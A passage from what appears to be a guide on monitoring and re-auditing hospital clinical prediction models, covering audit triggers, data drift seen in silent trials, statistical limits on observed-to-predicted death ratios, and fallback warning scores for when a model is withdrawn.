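| A marked shift in an important predictor | Performance on recent patients |
| A new use, ward or group of patients | The whole audit, starting with the intended use |
| A serious error or near miss | The part of the audit that should have caught it |
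| A performance measure outside its agreed limits | The search for a cause, with the model switched off if the limit is a stopping level |
| One year without an audit | The main results, overall and by subgroup |

Several of these changes occurred during the silent trials. During Kim and colleagues' trial, an update to the record system renamed medications, and the laboratory added more genes to the genetic test, so a sample that would once have been negative could now be positive. In the MRI trial, the model's most important predictor was the recorded reason for the appointment. The share of appointments with no reason given fell from about 15% in the training years to 5–6% by the time the hospital started using the predictions.

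Performance limits should allow for chance variation. About 125 deaths a quarter are expected among patients scored by the 24-hour model. If the hospital orders a new audit whenever the ratio of observed to predicted deaths leaves the range 0.8 to 1.25, a well-calibrated model will trigger one by chance in about 1% of quarters. A ratio below 0.8 may also mean that the alerts are preventing deaths, so the auditor should check whether deaths fell mainly among flagged patients.

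If a result reaches the stopping level, the hospital needs a replacement for the model. Liu and colleagues point out that withdrawing a model suddenly can itself cause harm, since staff may have come to rely on its alerts. For the 24-hour model, the ward can keep its existing warning score running and return to it the same day.
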